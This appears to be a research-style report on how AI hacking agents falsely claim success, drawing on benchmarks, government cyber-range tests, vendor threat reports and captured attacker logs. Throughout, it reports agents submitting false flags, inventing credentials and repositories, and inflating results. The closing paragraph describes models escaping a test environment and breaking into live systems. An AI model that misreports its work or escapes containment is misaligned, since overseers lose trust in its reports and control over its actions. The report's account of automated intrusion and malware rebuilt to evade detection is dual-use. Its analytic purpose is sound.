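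In one challenge, the website's home page contained encoded text. Three frameworks decoded it, got a joke phrase in curly brackets and submitted it as the flag. Any visitor to the site could have read that text, so the agents had again mistaken public information for a secret. The paper's table of all cases lists a fourth framework for the same challenge.

The table lists six frameworks that submitted false flags, on one to nine challenges each, but the paper's introduction mentions eight such frameworks. The other two may have made the mistake only after the researchers switched them to another model.

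Peng and colleagues found two causes of false successes. In most cases the agent mistook a string that looked like a flag for the real one. In others the surrounding software was at fault, and the agent made no false claim. One framework scanned everything the model wrote for text in the format of a flag. When the model wrote a placeholder, the software ended the task as a success, although the model had not treated it as the answer. Developers can fix the software, but Peng and colleagues think the agent's mistakes are hard to eliminate.

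The same could have happened in the GTG-1002 campaign, where a framework also moved attacks from one phase to the next. If the framework decided when to advance by scanning Claude's reports for certain words, some of the false successes could have come from the operators' own code. Anthropic describes the errors as Claude's, and nothing in its account suggests that the framework caused them, but a log that recorded only the framework's conclusion would not show which was responsible.

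False flags also prevented some frameworks from succeeding. In a challenge that required an agent to combine two weaknesses, one framework uploaded its own test string, written in the format of a flag, to see whether the server would process it. The server did, which meant that the attack worked, but the framework then treated the string as the real flag and stopped.

### When the target's answers mislead the agent

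A target can also mislead an agent on purpose, and *ATOBench* tests how agents respond. Five models, all running through Claude Code, attacked a practice web shop with known weaknesses in 450 sessions, arranged in 225 matched pairs. In one session of each pair, the agent received the shop's true answers. In the other, a program between the shop and the agent altered some of them. Both sessions used the same shop, weakness, tools and limits on time and tool calls.

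A session counted as a success only if the agent obtained evidence of the weakness and reported it, and its record supported the report. Two AI judges assessed all 450 reports without knowing which model had written them or whether the answers had been true. They agreed on 416, a third AI judge settled the rest, and a human expert audited every verdict.

| Weakness | Altered answer | Success with true answers | Success with altered answers |
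|---|---|---|---|
| One customer can read another's shopping basket | The first two attempts seem to return the agent's own basket, empty | 45.3% | 40.0% |
| The token that a user receives at login contains a scrambled copy of the password | The first token omits it | 84.0% | 58.7% |
| A form lets an attacker slip commands to the database (SQL injection) | Every recognised attack seems to fail or find nothing | 44.0% | 0% |

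All three deceptions make a real success look like a failure. They therefore test how many real findings an agent loses, which is *s* in the worked example, and provide little evidence about *f*, the chance that it reports a failure as a success. That little evidence favours the agents. In 48 pairs, the agent verified the token weakness with true answers and then received altered ones. With the altered answers, it never claimed the weakness without support. It still verified the weakness in 38 pairs, found the evidence but did not report it in one, and reached no conclusion in nine.

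The database deception fooled every model. Agents took a median of 14 more actions than in the matching session, nine of them repeats. In 19 of 75 sessions they tried a different approach, but none recovered the proof, although a working route remained open. When 18 pairs were repeated with twice the time, 15 of the 18 reports based on true answers identified the weakness in the shop's search function. With altered answers, 15 did not and three were ambiguous. The agents mostly accepted the apparent failure and reported it, which fits the earlier finding that agents handle plain refusals more honestly than partial data.

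The three results are hard to compare because the deceptions differed in persistence. The basket deception ended after two answers and the token deception after one, so an agent that tried again could get a true answer. The database deception never stopped for the attacks it recognised. Its total success could be due to this persistence as much as to the kind of evidence it concealed.

The opposite deception, such as the fake credentials discussed earlier, would directly test whether an agent falsely claims to have gained access. None of the three deceptions in *ATOBench* does this.

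### Whether stronger models make fewer false claims

Developers have reported progress on false claims in ordinary coding work, though other tests disagree. The evidence from hacking is thinner.

In the university study, GPT-5 had 55, 57 or 80 percent of its findings accepted, depending on the framework. Claude Sonnet 4 had 57 percent accepted in CyAgent, while the ARTEMIS version that used Sonnet 4 for sub-agents reached 82 percent. The framework seems to matter at least as much as the model, but the counts are tiny, and the 80 percent is four findings out of five.

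Peng and colleagues tested the effect of the model more directly by replacing DeepSeek-V3.2 in some of the frameworks. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best replacement overall. In the XBow-Comp framework, it raised the number of successful runs on medium challenges from 11 to 16. But in another framework, CTFSOLVER, it submitted a false flag on the challenge with the joke phrase, and XBow-Comp did the same when it ran on GPT-5.2. Neither framework appears in the table of false flags from the main experiment. These two cases show that stronger models can still make the mistake, but not that they make it as often.

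Opus 4.6 also removed some opportunities for false flags by finding the real one. Four frameworks had submitted false flags on the challenge that combined two weaknesses. When Peng and colleagues put Opus 4.6 into three simple frameworks, including one of those four, all three solved the challenge reliably.

So false claims can become rarer even if a model is no better at recognising failure. As in the worked example, precision rises with the success rate even when *f* stays the same. A stronger model would look more honest on the same targets because it failed less, but its operators would face the same problem when they moved on to harder targets.

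The *ATOBench* results also suggest that a capable model is not necessarily a careful one. GPT-5.5 verified the token weakness in 73.3 percent of sessions with true answers but only 20 percent with altered ones, the largest drop of the five models. GLM-5.2, which did worse than GPT-5.5 with true answers, improved slightly when the answers were false. With 15 sessions per model in each condition, that small improvement could easily be chance, but GPT-5.5's 53-point drop is less likely to be.

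### What a score leaves out

Suppose two agents each attempt 100 challenges and find 60 flags. On the other 40, one agent reports that it failed and the other submits invented flags. Both score 60, but an operator who checked their reports would find that all of the first agent's claimed successes were real and only 60 percent of the second agent's were.

Results from Peng and colleagues come close to this example. Two frameworks, CHYing and Cruiser, each had 17 successful runs on the easy and medium challenges, so they look equal by that measure alone. But CHYing submitted false flags on nine challenges, while Cruiser does not appear in the table of false flags.

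The incentive is the same as in the general tests that Kalai and colleagues criticised, where a wrong answer scores no worse than an admission of ignorance. A false flag can still reduce the agent's chance of finding the real one if it ends the run early, as it did for the framework that submitted its own test string, but the test scores that run as an ordinary failure.

Scores based on human judgement can have the same gap. Lin and colleagues awarded points for the difficulty and seriousness of each accepted finding and deducted nothing for rejected ones. The GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS came seventh out of 15 with 53.2 points, just ahead of a professional with 53.0. The researchers rejected five of its 11 findings and none of the professional's four. If they had deducted three points for each rejected finding, the number they awarded for the seriousness of a medium weakness, this version would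 have dropped to tenth place and the better ARTEMIS version from second to third.

A flag also gives the agent information that a real attacker lacks. The agent knows that a secret string exists, roughly what it looks like, and that finding it ends the task. In a real intrusion, the agent or its operator has to decide whether the goal has been reached, and a document's value is much harder to recognise than a flag. But searching for text in a particular format also causes some false claims that would never happen outside a test. The number of false flags an agent reports is therefore a poor estimate of the error rate in a real intrusion, and could be too high or too low.

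### The UK institute's December 2026 test

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI models, has built simulated company networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one representing a small, weakly defended company. On 1 December the institute announced that two OpenAI models had completed its hardest range, Zero Energy.

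AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that this network had stronger security controls and that its designers had not deliberately left a way in. The models found routes that the institute had not planned, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

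This is strong evidence of ability. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network were below 78 percent, it would have had less than a 5 percent chance of succeeding in all 12 runs. The result is also relevant to false claims, because an intrusion into a whole network takes many steps that depend on one another. An agent that relies on a credential that doesn't work gets stuck unless it notices the mistake. Both models must have avoided such errors or recovered from them, at least where the errors blocked their progress. This is better evidence that a model can check its own claims about access than any of the smaller tests provide.

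The number of completed runs does not show how many false claims the models made along the way. They may have reported dozens of useless logins and discarded each one after a test. The successful runs also cannot show whether either model would admit a failure, since neither had one to admit. In the worked example, precision is 100 percent whatever the value of *f* when every attempt succeeds. The failed runs of GPT-5.6 Sol would be more informative, because the model could have either admitted that the network was uncompromised or falsely reported success.

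False claims also had few consequences in this test. Thesis9 notes that no security team was watching the network. AISI had acknowledged in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its ranges lacked active defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alerts. A failed login in such a range wastes a little time and computing, but in a real company it can expose the intruder. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on evasion as well as on attack. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found a sharp rise in the model's overall hacking ability, but the model scored 52 percent on evasion, against 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model also did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

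The UK result is also a poor guide to what an ordinary user could do, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking and a mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra extra access at the start. Neither condition affects false claims much, though the extra access may have let the model skip some early guesses about credentials.

A cyber range would be a good place to measure what the completed runs leave out. Its designers know every valid password, so they could ask a model at fixed points to list the credentials it believes work, then check the list. They could also plant documents of known importance among worthless ones and ask the model to rank them. This second test would be harder to design, but it would check claims about the importance of documents, which a login attempt can't verify.

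## Whether false claims still held attackers back in 2026

In November 2025 Anthropic called Claude's false claims "an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks". This was a judgement about the technology in general, but it rested on a single campaign. Companies and researchers have since described many more operations. Few of their reports discuss false claims directly, so most of the evidence comes indirectly from how the attackers organised their work and what went wrong.

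Anthropic's September 2026 report covers hacking operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. By then the operating model of the 2025 campaign had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Some groups built their own frameworks, and others downloaded similar public ones. In the most automated cases, teams of agents scouted, broke into and stole from several victims at once, for hours or days, with minimal supervision.

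People still chose the targets, decided how to make money from the results and reviewed what the agents brought back. Anthropic also cautions that autonomy and harm are separate matters. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step.

The September report does not repeat the November warning, and its section on hacking never mentions hallucination, invented credentials or exaggerated findings. Perhaps the problem had become less important, but the two reports also had different purposes. In 2025 Anthropic had to explain why a campaign it called largely autonomous still needed people, and in 2026 it was documenting how much attackers had gained from AI. The later report describes how several groups tested their results, though again mostly in passing.

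### Checks built into the operations

Four of the groups had some way of testing results before they relied on them.

| Group | Operators | How they checked results |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and extorts the owners | Tested credentials before using or selling them |
| GTG-50020 | A Russian-speaking criminal | Re-tested findings for working access before adding them to a report |
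| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates | Told agents to require evidence, and tried attack code on their own copies of the target products |
| GTG-50029 | A French-speaking hacktivist | Had sub-agents vet findings from different AI models |

These checks vary a lot in quality. GTG-50014 used an external check on a large scale, trying credentials against the services that issued them. One affiliate's software searched 1.8 million Android apps for secrets that developers had left in the code, and sent the verified ones to a Telegram group as it went. An ordinary scanning program did the searching, so no language model could have invented a password at that stage.

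GTG-10007's tests on its own copies of products were external checks too, because attack code either works on a product or fails. The instruction to require evidence was weaker, since the agents judged what counted as evidence. GTG-50029's vetting had a similar weakness because different models tend to make the same mistakes. The hacktivist had a better test for stolen AI access keys, a custom scanner that validated them automatically.

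Anthropic doesn't say whether a person, a script or the same model did the re-testing for GTG-50020. That operator also ran a second system, in which agents attacked web applications without supervision and saved "potential findings" for later. The word "potential" suggests that somebody still had to sort them.

A fifth group, GTG-20006, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, used a different kind of check. Its agents monitored whether security products detected its malware and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. Although the agents read the results, the security products determined whether the malware passed.

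Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes similar habits among attackers who used other models. The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known weaknesses and validate code that exploits them. A suspected Chinese group used a public multi-agent tool to automatically find and validate weaknesses in attacks on a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform.

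Google Threat Intelligence Group also examined PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that sends a description of the phone's screen to Google's Gemini model and lets the model choose what to tap next. Its prompt includes rules against hallucination, so its developer expected false output and tried to prevent it. Whether the rules worked is unknown. In the experiment by Kaynar and colleagues, an instruction not to invent values helped only when the missing data was obvious.

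### How many attackers depended on an agent's reports

Most of the hackers that Anthropic banned did not rely on Claude to report from inside a victim's network. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts from March 2025 to March 2026 and found that only 54 (6.5 percent) used the model for lateral movement. Fewer than 12 used it with services for controlling a machine remotely, while 69 percent used it to develop capabilities, mostly malware. False claims hinder hackers less in that work, because a hacker can run a program on a private machine to see whether it works.

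The 6.5 percent figure doesn't show that distrust of the agent held back the other 93.5 percent. Many of those accounts may never have got far enough into a network to need help there, and others may have met refusals or preferred their existing tools. Guru and colleagues don't attribute the low share to false claims. They also selected accounts with enough detail to classify, so the share among all malicious users could be different.

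The proportion of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 percent in the first six months of their study to 56.1 percent in the second. They also saw more hackers of low and middling skill use the model in live operations, although better detection may account for some of the rise. If false claims were discouraging people from letting agents operate in networks, they were discouraging fewer people by early 2026.

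### Mistakes that cost a few minutes

On 28 November 2025, two weeks after Anthropic's warning, Sysdig observed an intrusion that succeeded despite containing apparent AI fabrications. It is the best-documented case of its kind. Brucato and Clark's reconstructed timeline shows that the early mistakes did little to hinder the attack.

The intruder began with a working credential that the victim had left in public cloud storage. Within six minutes, the intruder had tried and failed to take on two administrator roles, then succeeded with three other roles. The intruder next targeted a user whose name suggested administrator powers but who had none. Eight minutes after the start, a later attempt reached a real administrator. The cloud service accepted or refused each request at once, so nobody had to decide whether to believe a report.

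The account numbers that Brucato and Clark consider hallucinated were 123456789012 and 210987654321. The first may have come from the documentation for AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. AWS uses it as the sample account number in a help page on taking on a role in another account, which the intruder was trying to do, and in an example on another page of how to look up one's own account. A language model trained on such pages, or a person in a hurry, could easily have copied the sample without replacing it. The second number is the first written backwards, so it also looks like a placeholder. A third number from outside the victim's organisation may belong to a real account, so it could have come from somewhere else.

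Copying would make these numbers weaker evidence of AI, because people also forget to replace placeholders. Brucato and Clark have other evidence, including the speed of the coding and a session that the intruder named "claude-session". Copying would matter less to the question of false claims, because an agent that treats a sample value as real is mistaken about what it knows, whether it copied the value or made it up. The cloud service's records show what the intruder attempted but not what the model reported. The failed attempts were probably an agent's errors, but they may never have led to false success claims.

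Another invention could have mattered more. The intruder uploaded a script to set up an expensive machine for training AI models. The script was meant to download its training code from a repository under Anthropic's name, but according to Brucato and Clark, that repository does not exist. The script would have continued after the failed download with no training program to start. The intruder did launch a machine of this type but shut it down after five minutes, and Brucato and Clark could not establish why. If the missing code was the reason, the invented repository kept the intruder from achieving one purpose of the break-in, though it did not prevent the break-in itself.

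In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group described criminals who planned a mass attack using a zero-day, a weakness that the software's makers do not yet know about. Their code could bypass the second login step of a popular administration tool if the attacker already had a valid password. Google concluded with high confidence that an AI model had helped find the weakness and write the code, partly because the code's comments included a made-up severity score. The score was a false claim about importance, of the kind Anthropic reported in 2025, but the weakness was real and the score did not affect whether the code worked.

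### What captured sessions contain

Records of attackers' conversations with AI are much better evidence, because they include the agent's reports and the operator's replies. Two sets became public in the summer of 2026.

The first came from a hacker who ran AI agents on someone else's server. The server's owner found the agents and passed the hacker's files to OALABS, a malware research group. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes more than 1,000 sessions, in which Claude Opus 4.5 did most of the work and OpenAI's Codex did a little. It also describes files that document the breach of at least 14 companies.

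This hacker seems to have had little ability to check Claude's work. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that the prompts were often as vague as "recon this", and that Claude did the rest, including validating its own access. For each successful target, Claude also wrote a report explaining how it got in and estimating the dollar value of the stolen data. OALABS found one report, titled "Goldmine", that ranked the victims by projected ransom value.

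Most of the claims of access seem to have been good enough, since the breaches were real. The dollar figures are less certain. Help Net Security notes that nothing in the logs confirms that the hacker ever made money. The logs might not record a sale, so this doesn't prove that the estimates were wrong, but nobody is known to have tested them. An inexperienced operator could see that a login worked but had no obvious way to tell whether a company's files were worth $50,000 or nothing.

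The case also weakens the idea that attackers first needed a model that could detect its own failures. Claude Opus 4.5 was badly overconfident in the tests by Kaddour and colleagues, but an inexperienced person still used it to break into 14 companies, presumably because the companies were poorly defended and it is easy to tell whether an exploit has worked.

The second set is broader, with logs that many different hackers left on machines they used. Cisco Talos, the threat-research arm of the networking company Cisco, collected the logs. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reported the findings on 4 August.

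One operator in this set repeatedly caught false successes. The operator was building a system that sent bulk email to old addresses to find out which still worked, and relied on an AI agent for nearly all the programming. The system's statistics were often implausible. One report listed all 2,050 messages sent as delivered, although data from Google showed that the messages were failing an authentication check every day. The operator noticed and told the agent to work out what it had done wrong. Cisco Talos found that the agent spent a substantial share of the sessions fixing problems its own changes had caused.

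The false figures came from software the agent had written, which is not quite the same as an agent claiming a success in its own words, but the operator's reaction is still relevant. According to Cisco Talos, the operator knew email delivery well and programming poorly. Some old addresses always bounce in a bulk mailing, so a perfect delivery rate immediately looked wrong to the operator, though a novice might have been pleased with it.

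Other operators wrote checks into the standing instructions that their agents read at the start of every session. A Russian-speaking fraudster required the agent to verify any credential before adding it to a shared store. A French-speaking hacker who harvested credentials from vulnerable websites told the agent to sort its finds into valid and invalid files, keep a log, and never silently ignore an incomplete find. This hacker also let the agent run 121 kinds of command without asking, including ones that tested credentials with the companies that issued them.

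In that second operation, Cisco Talos also found wrong labels for weaknesses, overstated functions and features that did not work as advertised in the hacker's tools. The tools still collected data from 54 of 9,180 listed systems, a success rate of 0.6 percent. When real successes are that rare, fewer than three in 100 unchecked claims of success would be true at the error rates in the worked example. But the tools tried to extract files from each system they reported entering, so the hacker could count the files instead of relying on the claims.

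The Cisco Talos logs also include honest reports of failure. One agent tried to take control of a server and saw encouraging signs, including apparent crashes, but it never received the connection it was waiting for and recorded that the attack had failed. Another tested about 1.9 million passwords without a successful login, and Talos describes no false claim of one. A third treated a callback as confirmation of a weakness and moved on to probing internal systems, which may have been premature.

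Cisco Talos saw inexperienced people use agents to search for weaknesses and then send the agents' reports to companies that pay rewards for them. Talos expects that most of these reports will have little value and that the senders won't be able to answer questions about them. If the senders haven't checked a report, the company that receives it has to do so.

### Whether software or people did the checking

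One reading of these cases is that attackers automated the checks, which made false claims less of an obstacle. The pace of some operations strongly supports this. In the second quarter of 2026, according to SecurityBrief Asia, criminals went from planning to carrying out a mass theft of credentials in less than six hours. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) relays Google's finding that they took thousands. A person who spent ten minutes on each claim would have checked 36 in six hours. ITPro reports that agents managed the scanning and fixed problems as they arose, without manual intervention. One ShinyHunters affiliate took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens in about 34 hours, roughly one a minute, and Anthropic wrote that agents did nearly all of the work. In both cases, either software tested the credentials or they went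 untested.

The other reading is that attackers still relied on people to catch false claims. Anthropic reported that humans were still heavily involved in reviewing results, and that a person made every targeting decision in GTG-20006's intrusions. The email operator described by Cisco Talos caught the errors by hand. Talos also concluded that a hacker's existing skill largely determines what they can achieve with AI, which seems to contradict Anthropic's view that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Skilled hackers may achieve more partly because they can recognise bad results.

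"Review of results" is ambiguous, though. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that the operators had to validate every claimed result. The September report refers to people "reviewing exfiltration", meaning that they looked over the stolen data. Someone can read through stolen files to find the useful ones without checking any of the logins that led to them. On the evidence from 2026, it was probably more common for software to test whether an agent had got in and for people to decide whether what it found was worth having.

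Many of these attackers had also chosen work in which it was easy to tell whether the stolen data was valuable. Payment cards, login tokens and national identity numbers are obviously valuable, and criminals can learn a credential's price by trying to sell it. GTG-50014 graded its credentials for resale value, and Anthropic lists this grading alongside the login tests. A spy looking for one important memo in a ministry's archive can't use a market price to judge its value. Among the espionage cases, GTG-10007's collection system came closest to automating this judgement, by summarising material and scoring its intelligence value. But the system gathered only open-source material, so it could not mistake public information for secrets, and Anthropic doesn't mention any test of the scores.

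By mid-2026, false claims about access no longer seemed to stop attackers from running long operations with little supervision, at least against weak targets. A login test or a batch of stolen files could mostly make up for such claims. There is no comparable case in which an agent's opinion of a document's importance replaced a person's.

Better models could also explain some of the change, because an agent that fails less often has fewer failures to misreport. Brucato and Clark predicted in February that hallucinations in attacks would become rarer as agents grew more accurate. None of the cases can separate the effect of better models from that of better checks. The difference matters because a developer can restrict access to a strong model, but a script that tests passwords works equally well with any model a hacker can get.

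### Failures and stronger models

The published cases are a poor sample of everything attackers tried. Anthropic says that it chose the most notable and novel operations and that they are not typical misuse. It would probably not have included an operation that collapsed because its agent kept inventing passwords. Talos's logs have the opposite bias because they come from people careless enough to leave them behind, so they may miss skilled groups with better checks.

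In the GTG-50020 case, the operator attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, then tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. By the reasoning in the worked example, most of the successes that an agent reported against targets like that would be false. Anthropic doesn't say whether any of the operator's agents reported a success during the operation.

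The attackers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and credits their safeguards with greatly limiting such work. OALABS notes that the hacker in its case used models at least a generation behind. The 2026 cases therefore show what people managed with weaker models than the ones that completed the UK institute's hardest test.

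Cisco Talos points to an incident, disclosed by Hugging Face and OpenAI, that comes closer to full autonomy. During an authorised evaluation with relaxed safeguards, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment, combined several real weaknesses and broke into a company's live systems without human direction. Talos concluded that the capability exists and only malicious intent is missing. That seems right for breaking in. But evaluators give the models an objective, and an attacker with a thousand stolen documents still needs a person or a system that can tell which ones matter.
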